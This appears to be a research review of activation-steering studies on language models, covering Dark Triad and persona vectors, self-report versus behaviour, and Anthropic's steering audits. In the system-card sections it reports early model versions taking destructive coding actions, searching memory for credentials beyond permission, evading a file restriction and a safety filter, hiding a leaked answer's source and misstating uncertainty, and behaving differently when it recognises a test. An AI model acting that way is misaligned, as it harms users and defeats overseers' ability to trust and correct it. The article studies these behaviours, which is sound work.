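The large $d$ shows that the rise wasn't random variation between runs. It is little evidence of whether the rise would appear in other scenarios, which depends on how much the effect varies between scenarios. Four of the 12 scenarios account for about three-quarters of the total increase: reporting a colleague's error for personal advantage, claiming credit for the team's work, letting a profitable misunderstanding stand and retaliating for an insult. Berg and Lulla also used the 12 scenarios to choose the number of features and the steering strength.

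The experiments included no random or unrelated directions for comparison. This matters most for the moral dilemmas, where steering the features down should have made the model endorse harm less often. The rate instead rose from 20% to 38%, so part of the increase from steering up may also come from disturbing the model.

### Exploitation, empathy and lying

Cognitive empathy means recognising what other people feel, while affective empathy means sharing those feelings. People high in Dark Triad traits often have cognitive empathy but little affective empathy. Berg and Lulla conclude that steering reproduced this pattern, leaving cognitive empathy intact while callousness nearly doubled.

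Cognitive empathy fell by only about a fifth as many points as callousness rose. But the runs varied so little that the fall has a $d$ of about −10, nearly as large as the headline result, so it is inconsistent to call the headline effect huge and treat this one as no effect. The questionnaire also relies on the model's own description of how well it reads emotions. Checking whether the ability was intact would require a test with right answers, such as identifying how a character in a story feels.

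The deception game has a similar problem. In each round, the model sees what two options would pay itself and another player, then tells that player which option is better for them. Its answers were the same with and without steering, and Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training may protect honesty more strongly than it prevents exploitation. But when they swapped the two options' payoffs as a check, the model still recommended option B, so its answers can't show whether it would lie for profit. The Machiavellian prompt didn't change the answers either, so the game probably couldn't detect a change.

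The better evidence comes from two of the 12 scenarios, one in which the model could let a colleague take the blame and one in which it could hide a defect from a car buyer. Both stayed at the lowest score under steering. Their scores can rise, because the Machiavellian prompt's average of 4.83 is possible only if both scored at least 3. So the three features increased some kinds of exploitation without affecting these two kinds of deception. The line between exploitation and deception is unclear, though. Letting a misunderstanding stand counted as exploitation, and the steered model also began to endorse hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner.

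If the model had a single general trait of "bad character", strengthening it should have raised all of these scores. The results are some evidence against that, as is OpenAI's finding that a toxic persona feature made GPT-4o give criminal advice but no false facts. The three Dark Triad features also had different effects when the researchers amplified them separately. The manipulation feature mainly affected exploitation, while the one for acting without consequences also increased aggression and callousness. The paper says that the three features together had a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects, but the separate rises it reports, 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32, add up to 0.85, slightly more than the combined rise of 0.77.

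Two scenarios are too few to establish that exploitation and deception have separate mechanisms. The evidence would be much stronger if another feature increased lying without changing exploitation. Training may also spread bad behaviour more widely than steering does. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on as few as 36 questionnaire items. The models' behaviour then shifted on several tests, in ways that resembled the patterns the researchers had measured in 318 people. It seems wise for safety tests to measure exploitation and deception separately in either case.

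### What a model reports and what it does

Berg and Lulla also tried three features found by searching the labels for words such as "narcissistic". These raised the model's score on the Dark Triad questionnaire but not on the new scenarios, and they conclude that the features changed the model's self-description but not its behaviour. But the same features raised its endorsement of harm in the moral dilemmas to 51%, about as much as the main three did. The scenarios are also close to self-report, since the model rated its answers from 1 to 5 under a system prompt saying that it was taking a personality questionnaire.

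Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They applied the same steering to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters during two games and two questionnaires. In one game, players turn over cards for points and risk hitting a losing card. In the other, they pump up a balloon that may burst. One questionnaire covers the Big Five personality traits, and the other asks directly about risky activities. The researchers measured the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers, so they needed no grader.

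They built vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups. For each vector they measured the swing, meaning the difference between a result $R$ with the vector added and with it subtracted, and divided it by the standard deviation of the swings from random vectors:

$$z = \frac{R(+\alpha) - R(-\alpha)}{\text{SD of random swings}}$$

Unlike the $d$ in the Dark Triad study, this measure compares the effect of steering with the effect of pushing the model in random directions. The threshold was a swing of more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average. The table gives the median for each group.

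| Source of the vector | Methods | Behaviour | Self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game, such as to flip as many cards as possible | 2 | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| The model's own choices in the game | 2 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 3 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 2 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from descriptions of people, including the Big Five profiles, met the threshold in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but in none of the 40 for the games. A model steered with them described itself as a risk-taker but played the games as before. Vectors from the model's own choices changed how it played but not how it described itself. With either kind of vector, stronger steering didn't eliminate the difference between the questionnaire and game results.

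Only the instruction vectors changed both, and much of their effect on the games came from cues other than risk. For example, an instruction to flip as many cards as possible conveys large quantities as well as risk. When the researchers removed twelve directions for quantities, task wording and similar cues, these vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour and no longer met the threshold at any strength. The vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%.

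Even those vectors don't seem to represent a general taste for risk, since they kept only 7% of their effect when tested on the other game. To build them, the researchers separated game positions where the model would turn over many cards from those where it would turn over few. The vectors may therefore partly represent how favourable a position looks. People's risk-taking also varies between areas of life, and Kocielnik and colleagues point out that a general factor explains only part of it, so a weak link between tasks isn't unique to language models.

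They also combined a vector $\hat{B}$ that changes behaviour with a vector $\hat{S}$ that changes self-description:

$$v = \text{normalize}\left[(1-\beta)\hat{B} + s\beta\hat{S}\right]$$

Here $\beta$ sets the balance between the two, and $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$. With $s = +1$, behaviour and self-description moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With $s = -1$, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks. Combining vectors restored agreement only in that two separate pushes happened to point the same way. It did not reveal a shared trait that controls both, and the measure did not compare the sizes of the two changes.

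Other studies also separate what a model reports from what it does or knows:

- In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), subtracting a "knowledge" direction raised the rate at which a model denied knowing answers from 5% to 70%, although it still gave those answers on a separate check. Random directions of equal size raised it by at most 10 points. The test had only 20 questions per condition.
- In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning for extraversion worked well on a multiple-choice questionnaire but less well on open answers to realistic situations and on language style.
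- Konrad, in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, asked three models about emotion-like states during interventions on their activations. Misleading examples in the prompt pulled the reports towards the examples' answers.

### When the tone changes but the choice doesn't

Graded text can mislead in the same way as self-description. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built mean-difference vectors for altruism and forgiveness in Qwen2.5-7B. They had the model play economic games and explain its decisions, then compared a grader's ratings of the answers with the decisions.

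For altruism, the ratings and the model's behavior in games mostly agreed. In a game where the model could give away any part of $100, it gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. A better tone can't explain that increase. However, in a game about compensating someone for an earlier loss, the strongest steering tripled the altruism ratings but raised the payment by only 50%. Subtracting a large multiple of the vector should have made the model less generous, but in some games it made the model more generous.

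Adding the forgiveness vector raised the grader's ratings in every game, but in several games the model's choices became less forgiving. One game asked how much money to entrust to a partner who had previously kept everything. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, it was more likely to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and point to the possible gains from investing. The grader rewarded the language of reconciliation, so an experiment that relied on the grader alone would have counted this as successful steering.

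### Telling the explanations apart

Steering may raise several scores for a trait for at least three reasons. The model may have one representation of the trait that influences its results on all the tests. Steering may have changed the model's wording in a way that affects scores from both graders and questionnaires. Or the tests may depend on separate mechanisms that people call by one name, as with the different forms of sycophancy.

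One way to distinguish them is to build one vector from the model's choices in one task and another from written descriptions of the trait, then try both on everything. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Vector from choices in task A | Vector from descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| One shared trait | Changes choices in tasks A and B, and self-description | Changes the same three things |
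| Wording only | Makes no prediction | Changes graded text and self-description, but no choices |
| Separate mechanisms | Changes choices in task A, with little effect elsewhere | Changes self-description, with little effect on choices |

Kocielnik and colleagues came close to running this experiment, and their risk-taking results fit separate mechanisms best. The altruism results fit a shared trait better, because the vector came from written answers and still changed how much money the model gave away. But it was tested in only one small model, mostly in games about dividing money. The forgiveness vector's effect looks more like a change of wording. The Big Five results fit more than one explanation, since the researchers built each feature's test set from written reactions and then measured choices between written pieces of advice.

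The experiment can't fully distinguish a change in wording from the involvement of separate mechanisms, because both explanations predict that a vector built from descriptions won't change choices. For graded text, a researcher could have another model rewrite the steered answers in a neutral tone without changing the advice. If the ratings then fall back to their unsteered level, the effect was in the wording, but if they stay high, the advice itself has changed.

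A negative result also needs careful interpretation, because a vector can miss part of a shared trait. Ablation would give strong evidence for a shared trait if removing one direction reduced the unsteered model's generosity in games, in its advice to others and in its description of itself, while removing unrelated directions did not.

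## Steering in safety audits of production models

Much of the work that companies now give language models is programming, which is very different from answering questionnaires or playing economic games. The model reads files, runs commands and can do real damage. Anthropic has steered models during such work as part of its safety tests, and publishes the results in system cards, the long reports that accompany its new models.

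Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes several of these experiments in detail. The researchers ran them on early versions of the model and believe that the reckless behaviour they studied is much rarer and milder in the final version.

### Replaying real coding sessions

The main experiment concerns destructive actions, meaning steps that are hard or impossible to undo and that the user had not authorised or had explicitly ruled out. For example, a model might delete files without being asked, overwrite a colleague's work, or change a live database when the user had only asked what was wrong with it.

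The researchers found real cases of destructive behaviour in records of Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, its programming tool. They cut each record off just before the destructive step and had the model continue from there, with and without steering. These cases are more realistic than invented questions, but a model had already acted destructively in all of them, so the results don't show how often users would encounter such behaviour. Monitoring ordinary use gives a better idea of frequency. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks or switched them off in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

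The researchers steered Mythos Preview with three kinds of vector:

- Emotion vectors came from the model's activations on stories in which characters feel a particular emotion.
- Persona vectors came from Anthropic's earlier method, applied to characters such as a perfectionist.
- SAE features came from an autoencoder that the researchers trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

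They added each vector at every token, sometimes at several layers. They picked a large panel of candidates whose labels seemed relevant, and report that three groups had reliable effects. The card shows the size of these effects only in a chart, so the last column of the table gives approximate readings from *Section 4b*, an online summary of the card.

| Vectors | Examples | Thinking before acting | Destructive actions |
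|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions | peaceful, relaxed | less often | about +4 points |
| Negative emotions | frustration, paranoia | more often | about −5 to −6 points |
| Careful characters | perfectionist, cautious, analytical | more often | about −5 to −6 points |

Each figure is the rate with the vector added minus the rate with it subtracted. If adding and subtracting had equal and opposite effects, adding a calm vector would have raised the rate only about two points above the rate without steering. These changes are small compared with the increases of 50 points or more in some experiments on open models.

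Measuring the difference this way cancels out any damage that steering causes equally in both directions, which is useful because Anthropic reports no results for random or unrelated vectors in this experiment. General disturbance also can't easily explain why positive and negative emotions had opposite effects.

### Acting without stopping to think

The model was more dangerous when steered to be relaxed than when steered to be frustrated or paranoid, which most people would probably not expect. Anthropic's explanation is that steering changed how often the model used thinking blocks, in which it writes out its reasoning before it acts. Destructive actions were less likely when the model did this, apparently because the reasoning drew attention to the risks. Calm vectors made thinking blocks less common, while vectors for negative emotions and careful characters made them more common. Anthropic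 compares the effect of negative emotions to the way people in a bad mood tend to ruminate and feel less able to act.

Suppose that a share $q$ of continuations include a thinking block. Let $d_1$ be the rate of destructive actions in those continuations and $d_0$ the rate in the rest. The overall rate is then

$$D = q\,d_1 + (1-q)\,d_0$$

In a hypothetical example, a model acts destructively 10% of the time when it thinks first ($d_1$) and 30% of the time when it doesn't ($d_0$). If a calm vector reduces how often the model thinks first ($q$) from 40% to 20%, the overall rate of destructive actions rises from 22% to 26%, even if $d_1$ and $d_0$ stay the same.

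Researchers could test this explanation by forcing every continuation to begin with a thinking block, or by preventing all of them from doing so. If the explanation is right, calm vectors should then have little effect on destructive actions. Anthropic doesn't report such a test, so the change in thinking could instead be a side effect of whatever makes the model act more rashly. The chart also counts only whether a thinking block appears, so it wouldn't show if steering also shortened the model's reasoning or made it less careful.

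The researchers also measured the same vectors in sessions without steering. Before a destructive action, the vectors for positive emotions were more active, and those for negative emotions and carefulness were less active, than in similar sessions where the model stopped to think and did nothing harmful. According to *Section 4b*, the difference for positive emotions grew from about 0.25 to 0.6 standard deviations over the five actions before the destructive one.

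This makes the case considerably stronger than steering alone would, because the vectors' activity without steering also correlates with destructive behaviour, as the steering results would suggest. But in the comparison sessions the model both avoided damage and stopped to think, so the vectors' activity may predict only whether the model is about to pause. Comparing destructive actions with harmless ones that the model also took without stopping to think would show whether the activity predicts destructiveness or only the lack of a pause.

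Post-training may have strengthened the tendency to pause. When the researchers ran the base and post-trained models on the same text, the emotion vectors were about equally active in both, but the vectors for careful characters were more active in the post-trained model. The post-trained model also took destructive actions modestly less often, but it cheated on tasks and exceeded the user's instructions more often.

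Anthropic had trouble tracing these changes to particular features. A feature's effect often changed during post-training, and the features whose activity shifted most weren't clearly the ones with the largest steering effects. Vetter and colleagues had found a similar pattern in open models after harmful fine-tuning. Anthropic sometimes had more success searching the training data for characteristic phrases and commands, which turned up examples that had directly rewarded very similar behaviour.

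### When more of a feature means less of the behaviour

In one coding session, a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model didn't have the necessary credentials and said so. The user replied that the model had managed this before, and it then looked for credentials in places it had no permission to search, including the memory of a running program. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active on and off throughout the session and peaked when the model proposed reading that memory.

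Amplifying this feature made the search less likely, the opposite of what we would expect if the feature drove it. As the strength increased, the share of continuations in which the model kept searching fell from about 90% to nearly zero (by *Section 4b*'s reading of the chart), while refusals rose to 100%. The model stopped and described the task as unsafe. Subtracting the feature also reduced the search, but without refusals. The model didn't consider searching for credentials and tried to finish the task by ordinary means.

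In other settings, for which the card gives no data, moderate amplification made the bad behaviour more common and strong amplification led to refusal. Anthropic says that strongly amplifying features linked to overeager, deceptive or rule-breaking actions often suppressed those actions well before the text became incoherent.

The researchers think such a feature represents both the forbidden act and disapproval of it. Weak steering would activate the concept of the act and make the act more likely, while strong steering would add enough disapproval to trigger a refusal. As evidence, they report that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the unsafe-code feature are all intense and negative, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. This also fits the first experiment, in which negative emotions made the model more cautious.

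The evidence for this explanation is thin, though. The highest cosine similarity was only 0.13, and vectors for negative emotions probably resemble one another, so ten matches are weaker evidence than they seem. A better test would be to remove a refusal direction from the activations while amplifying the feature. If disapproval stops the behaviour, the behaviour should then keep getting more common as the strength rises. When researchers amplified Claude 3 Sonnet's hatred feature, the model condemned itself, which may have been an early case of the same effect.

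A simple model shows how the reversal could arise. Let $a(\alpha)$ be the probability that the model considers the act at steering strength $\alpha$, and $r(\alpha)$ the probability that it then refuses. It carries out the act with probability

$$P(\alpha) = a(\alpha)\,\left(1 - r(\alpha)\right)$$

Both $a$ and $r$ can rise steadily while $P$ rises and then falls. In the following invented example, strength is a fraction of the typical activation length.

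| Strength | Considers the act | Refuses after considering it | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 0 | 40% | 5% | 38% |
| 0.05 | 70% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 90% | 9% |

Researchers who tested only a strength of 0.05 would conclude that the feature promotes the act and might subtract it to make the model safer, while those who tested only 0.10 would conclude that it prevents the act and might add it instead. A limit on incoherent answers wouldn't reveal the problem, because a refusal is coherent.

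Comparing addition with subtraction can also mislead. In the example, the rate at 0.10 minus the rate at −0.10 is −1 point, which looks like no effect, although steering in either direction lowered the rate by almost 30 points. The chart for the emotion vectors uses this kind of difference, so it could hide a similar curve. Testing a range of strengths in both directions and counting refusals separately would avoid both mistakes.

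### Two cover-ups

Anthropic also examined two coding sessions in which earlier versions of Mythos Preview hid what they had done. In the first, the model got around a restriction on which files it could edit, and designed the workaround to disable itself afterwards. The stated reason, keeping later file comparisons tidy, was at least plausible. In the second, the model had instructions not to look at certain records because they contained the answer to its task, but it came across the answer in a search that was accidentally too broad. It submitted that answer without disclosing where it came from, and deliberately overstated its uncertainty so that the result wouldn't look suspicious. The researchers haven't seen this kind of cover-up in the final version.

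A feature for strategic manipulation was active during both cover-ups. A feature for concealed or deceptive actions was also active during the first, and one for avoiding suspicion was active during the second. In the second session, no worrying feature was active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active.

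The card reports no steering in either session. Mythos Preview concealed things without any intervention, and nobody knows whether the features contributed. In the 2024 secrecy demonstration, by contrast, the feature clearly had an effect, but the model lied only when steered.

They may have been responding to the model's own words, since in the second session the model's visible reasoning included how to avoid looking suspicious. A third session is more informative. After a safety filter blocked the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, the model planned a way around the block. Several secrecy features were active as it wrote the plan, although the text mentioned neither secrecy nor evasion.

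For that session the researchers also used an activation verbalizer, a model that is trained to describe activations in words and sometimes invents details. Its descriptions suggested that Mythos Preview considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the secrecy features tracked the model getting around a check rather than a belief that doing so was wrong.

The unsafe-code result makes it even riskier to infer from these features' activity what they do. An active manipulation feature could be driving a cover-up, or it could represent some disapproval that was too weak to stop it. The researchers could test this by cutting the sessions off just before the concealment begins, then ablating the feature in some continuations and amplifying it in small steps in others. They had already used nearly the same procedure for destructive actions.

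A feature that accompanies manipulation can be used to monitor for it, even if the feature doesn't cause it. During training, Anthropic flagged sessions where a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. A Claude model then filtered out cases where the model under study was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

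### Sentences about trains

Anthropic also uses steering to check its safety tests themselves. A model may behave well partly because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers build vectors from prompts in which an agent recognises a test and similar prompts in which it doesn't. They then subtract these vectors while the model takes the usual tests, and see whether its behaviour gets worse.

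Steering could itself make a model behave worse. If safety training is easy to disrupt, steering along any of many directions unrelated to the feature being tested could make the model accept requests it normally refuses. Unless auditors test such directions as a control, they might mistakenly conclude that the model had only been pretending to behave well.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic therefore made control vectors from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and another about it leaving. The resulting directions reflect real differences in meaning that have no bearing on safety, which arguably makes them a stricter comparison than random vectors.

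The researchers scaled the vectors so that a strength of 1.0 matched the average length of an activation in the middle layer, and subtracted them at a strength of 0.1. This was roughly the highest strength at which garbled or otherwise strange output remained negligible. An audit needs to limit steering strength because a grader can mistake confused answers for misconduct, and a confused model may fail to notice that a request is harmful. The 0.1 isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.4 for GPT-4o, because OpenAI steered one layer and Anthropic steered all layers.

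Subtracting the test-recognition vectors made Mythos Preview moderately more likely to misbehave. The largest change was in how far it cooperated with people trying to misuse it. On a scale up to 10, it averaged about 1.55 for this with two of the three vectors, compared with about 1.2 for the controls, according to *Section 4b*. The score for deceiving users also rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4.

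Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published two months earlier, describes steering with the same controls and strength, and includes a test of sycophancy. Sycophancy scores stayed close to zero whether the researchers subtracted test-recognition vectors or neutral ones, so they gave no sign that Opus 4.6 avoided flattery only because it suspected a test. However, the steering may have been incomplete. In a separate blackmail test, it nearly eliminated the model's remarks about being tested, but internal signs that the model recognised the test remained fairly common.

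### What the controls revealed in a later model

In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed more clearly why the neutral sentences are useful. This time the researchers used five neutral vectors and a strength of only 0.01. The test-related vector with the clearest effect came from the contrast between agents that behave differently when watched and those that don't. Subtracting it made Mythos 5 mention being tested less often and misbehave more. But the neutral vectors also changed the rate of misbehaviour, by amounts that Anthropic describes as comparable or smaller.

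So even at a tenth of the earlier strength, a vector derived from sentences unrelated to safety could apparently affect misbehaviour about as much as the vector being studied. Without the controls, the researchers might have attributed the whole increase in misbehaviour to the model no longer recognising the test. The neutral vectors had no consistent effect on how often the model mentioned being tested, so there is better evidence that the studied vector had a specific effect on that measure.

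Neutral vectors can't reveal everything else a test-recognition vector contains. Anthropic cites evidence that another of the three vectors, which contrasts a test with an ordinary conversation, may also make the model friendlier and more conversational. The researchers tried to deal with this by comparing several vectors for the same concept.

In another experiment, on a slightly different version of Mythos 5, the researchers subtracted vectors for being graded while the model worked on programming tasks taken from its training. The model then less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct or said that it had followed the user's instructions. The content of its solutions stayed largely the same. These habits seem to depend partly on the model representing a grader, though a user might well take them for conscientiousness.

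Internal signs of being graded were much rarer in records of ordinary use within Anthropic, so a habit that researchers measure during training could be weaker in practice. But when they rewrote the training tasks to look more like ordinary use, the habits became less common while the signs of being graded fell only modestly. Other cues in the training tasks must therefore encourage the habits too.

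The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports no steering in its section on model internals. Anthropic instead translated activations from an early version into words. In one session, the model wrote that it had compared two strategies for a computer game by running them, which it had no means of doing. The descriptions of its activations at that point referred to an invented experiment. If the descriptions are accurate, the model represented its claim as false while making it, but only an intervention could show whether that representation influenced what it wrote.

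## Evidence that a direction may not stand for the trait it is named after

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes a vector that steers a language model towards any of four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it is added. One of these tasks is writing with a negative tone. The vector is a counterexample to the assumption, made in most steering studies, that a direction has one meaning and that pushing further along it gives more of the same behaviour. In another experiment, two vectors each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

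### How the vectors were trained

Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, did not compute the vectors from averages or take them from an SAE, but trained them directly to change the model's output. The model's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the numbers in the vector to lower a loss. In its simplest form, a loss of this kind is

$$L(v) = -\log p_v(y \mid x) + \lambda\,\text{KL}\left(p_v \,\|\, p\right)$$

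Here $y$ is an example of the desired response to prompt $x$, and $p_v$ and $p$ are the probabilities given by the steered and unsteered models. The first term falls when steering makes the example more probable. The KL term grows as steering changes the model's predictions, which discourages unnecessary changes. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

To get one direction that does four jobs, training has to find a single $v$ that works at four strengths $\alpha_i$, where $L_i$ uses examples of task $i$:

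$$\min_v \; \sum_{i=1}^{4} L_i(\alpha_i v)$$

For the other experiment, the corresponding goal is to make $L_1(v_1) + L_2(v_2) + L_3(v_1 + v_2)$ small.

### The two assumptions that fail

Hewitt takes two assumptions from a 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic. The first, "intensity as scaling", is that a larger activation along a direction represents more of the concept, or more confidence that it is present. If a text only probably refers to Monday, the Monday direction should be active, but less strongly than if the reference were certain. The vector with four uses violates this assumption, since changing its length changes the task. The second, "composition as addition", is that a model represents a combination of concepts by adding their vectors. For example, it would represent feedback in an informal style by adding a vector for feedback to one for informality. The pair of vectors whose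 sum does something unrelated violates this second assumption.

A network can easily behave in this way, because its later layers are nonlinear. In an invented example, let $p$ be the activation's position along $v$, and let a later layer compute

$$b_c(p) = \text{ReLU}(p-c+1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(p-c) + \text{ReLU}(p-c-1)$$

This equals 1 when $p = c$ and 0 whenever $p$ is at least 1 away from $c$. Four such detectors, with $c$ at 2, 4, 6 and 8, would respond to four different strengths of one vector, and each could trigger a different task.

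Adding two vectors can also fail to combine their effects. Suppose that three units compute $\text{ReLU}(p_1 - p_2)$, $\text{ReLU}(p_2 - p_1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(p_1 + p_2 - 1)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are positions along the two vectors. A push of 1 along either vector alone activates only that vector's unit, but a push of 1 along both activates only the third unit.

The effect of even an ordinary vector isn't proportional to its strength. Adding a vector changes both the length and the angle of an activation, but many models rescale activations to a standard length before each layer processes them, so most of the effect comes from the change in angle. Adding a perpendicular vector 0.4 times as long as the activation turns the activation by 22 degrees, while one 0.8 times as long turns it by 39 degrees and one 8 times as long turns it by 83 degrees. The forum post *A geometric account of activation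 steering through angle* reports that methods that only rotate activations have steered better than plain addition on several benchmarks.

### Whether the vectors are too unnatural to count

One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial. Each has many adjustable numbers, and training could set them to exploit quirks of the network that ordinary text never triggers. Mean-difference vectors and SAE features come from the model's activations on text, so they may correspond to concepts in a way that Hewitt's vectors don't.

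Hewitt sees no reason to call the usual vectors more natural. An average of activations in a high-dimensional space is also a strange object, and vectors trained by gradient descent steer better while preserving text quality. Hewitt asks anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define naturalness formally and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples.

The reply's appeal to better steering is weak, because steering better doesn't make a vector natural. A reasonable definition of "natural" might depend on whether ordinary text moves activations along the vector's direction, and by how much. SAE features meet the first condition because training selects directions that text activates. Projecting ordinary activations onto Hewitt's vectors would show whether those vectors meet it too.

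Many successful demonstrations, including the one with the praise feature, don't meet the second condition because they used strengths far outside the natural range. The effect of ordinary features can also change with strength. For example, strongly amplifying Anthropic's unsafe-code feature led to refusals. The objection therefore holds for SAE features and persona vectors mainly at near-natural strengths, where steering often has little effect.

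### What this means for SAE features and persona vectors

Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear, and rejects only the stronger claim that linearity is reliable enough to build interpretability and safety work on. The experiments don't show that any existing persona vector has four meanings. A researcher who finds that flattery rises smoothly over a range of steering strengths has direct evidence about that vector, over that range and on those prompts. Hewitt's results make it riskier to assume that the pattern continues at higher strengths, or that adding a humour vector would produce flattering jokes.

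This evidence also leaves open whether SAEs describe activations correctly. A sum of features can match an activation closely even if later layers respond nonlinearly to that sum. It is therefore risky to predict the effect of strong steering from a good description of the activation.

The evidence on whether ordinary vectors can be combined is mixed. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) treats interference between attributes as a central problem of steering several at once, and replaces the separate vectors with a nonlinear classifier that computes a new direction for each activation. But Baez and colleagues got better results in Llama 3.1 8B with two sycophancy vectors than with one combined vector, so adding vectors sometimes works well enough to be useful.

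The best direction may also depend on the starting activation. *Curveball Steering* (2026) grouped the negative examples in a dataset about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) by the similarity of their activations. The mean-difference vectors for the separate groups differed substantially from the vector for the whole dataset. Some difference is expected, because grouping examples by their negative activations also groups them by chance variation, which then enters each group's vector. If the differences are more than chance, a single persona vector is an average that may suit few individual prompts.

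*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) offers another explanation for uneven results. In that account, concept directions overlap, and a vector estimated from many samples usually deviates from the ideal direction for a given prompt. Whether steering works then depends partly on which way the vector deviates.

### Whether behaviour can identify one direction

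Suppose that a vector does steer a trait smoothly. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this can't single it out as the direction for that trait. For small pushes, the change in the model's output is approximately $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive each output is to each number in the activation. If some vector $v_0$ has no effect, so that $J v_0 = 0$, then

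$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

So $v$ and $v + v_0$ steer identically, although they can point in very different directions. This is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from the exact direction of a steering vector. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the vector captures a trait, because both vectors share the component that steers the model and differ only by $v_0$, which has no effect.

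The experiments covered five traits, including politeness and agreeableness, in Llama 3.1 8B and a small Qwen model. They compared mean-difference vectors with vectors along which the activations varied most. The two kinds of vector had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, but the resulting trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations in every case.

The two sentiment vectors for Llama have a similarity of −0.54, so they point in partly opposite directions. If one made the text more cheerful, the other should make it gloomier, unless the rest of that vector compensated. Two vectors that barely affected sentiment would also look equivalent, so the comparison is informative only for traits that the vectors clearly changed.

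### Features that predict a behaviour without controlling it

A direction can also be easy to read from the activations but have little influence on what the model writes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) links this to the model's last step, which turns an activation into word probabilities: steering works best when that step translates the added vector into support for the right words. "Continent" scored 0.70 on the paper's measure of linear accessibility, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Concepts related to odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01. These are factual concepts with short answers, so the measure may be less informative about a trait that shows in the tone of a whole reply.

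*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) gives the most detailed case for traits. Yap trained SAEs on a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and looked for five traits that matter when a model acts as an agent. For each trait, Yap trained a linear probe on the SAE features to distinguish prompts meant to bring the trait out from prompts meant to suppress it. The steering vector was the sum of the features' decoder vectors, each multiplied by its probe weight. The model then worked on 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user a question.

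The probes for two of the traits, eagerness to use tools and "risk calibration" (a preference for new approaches and uncertain outcomes), used the same SAE and were about equally accurate. Their directions were nearly perpendicular. The table gives effects as Cohen's $d$.

| Measure | Tool-use vector | Risk vector |
|---|---|---|
| Variance the probe explains ($R^2$) | 0.792 | 0.795 |
| Tool calls other than questions to the user, in the paper's summary | 0.39 | 0.00 |
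| The vector's own target behaviour, at strength 2 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Completing a task without asking the user anything, at strength 2 | 0.68 | 1.29 |

Yap concludes that the risk direction predicts behaviour but is causally inert. However, this conclusion rests on the number of tool calls, which the tool-use vector was built to increase. The study measures risk as the share of tool calls that run code or write files, and on that measure the risk vector had an effect of 0.40. With 50 tasks per condition, this result is suggestive at best, but the effect is too large to call the direction inert. A fairer conclusion is that two equally good probes gave vectors that steered differently, and that the probes' accuracy did not predict this difference.

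The last row of the table shows a problem with the measure of autonomy. A run counts as autonomous if the model never asks the user anything, even if it does nothing else. According to the paper's summary, the model made no tool calls in 70% of runs with the risk vector, compared with 38% without steering. Much of the apparent autonomy may therefore be inactivity. By contrast, the autonomy vector reduced questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10.

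Adding the deference vector made the model ask the user questions less often, the opposite of what its name suggests. Yap had defined deference as following instructions literally and not challenging them or offering suggestions. A model like that might ask fewer questions, so the vector could still represent deference as Yap defined it, and the number of questions could be a poor measure of it. Either way, someone who added the vector to make an agent check with its user more often would have made it check less.

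All five vectors made the model less likely to ask the user questions, although they were nearly perpendicular to each other. Yap interprets this as a single tendency to act rather than defer, which many directions can influence. None of the 35 steered conditions used a random vector, so steering this model strongly enough in any direction might also make it less likely to ask questions.

### When steering has to happen

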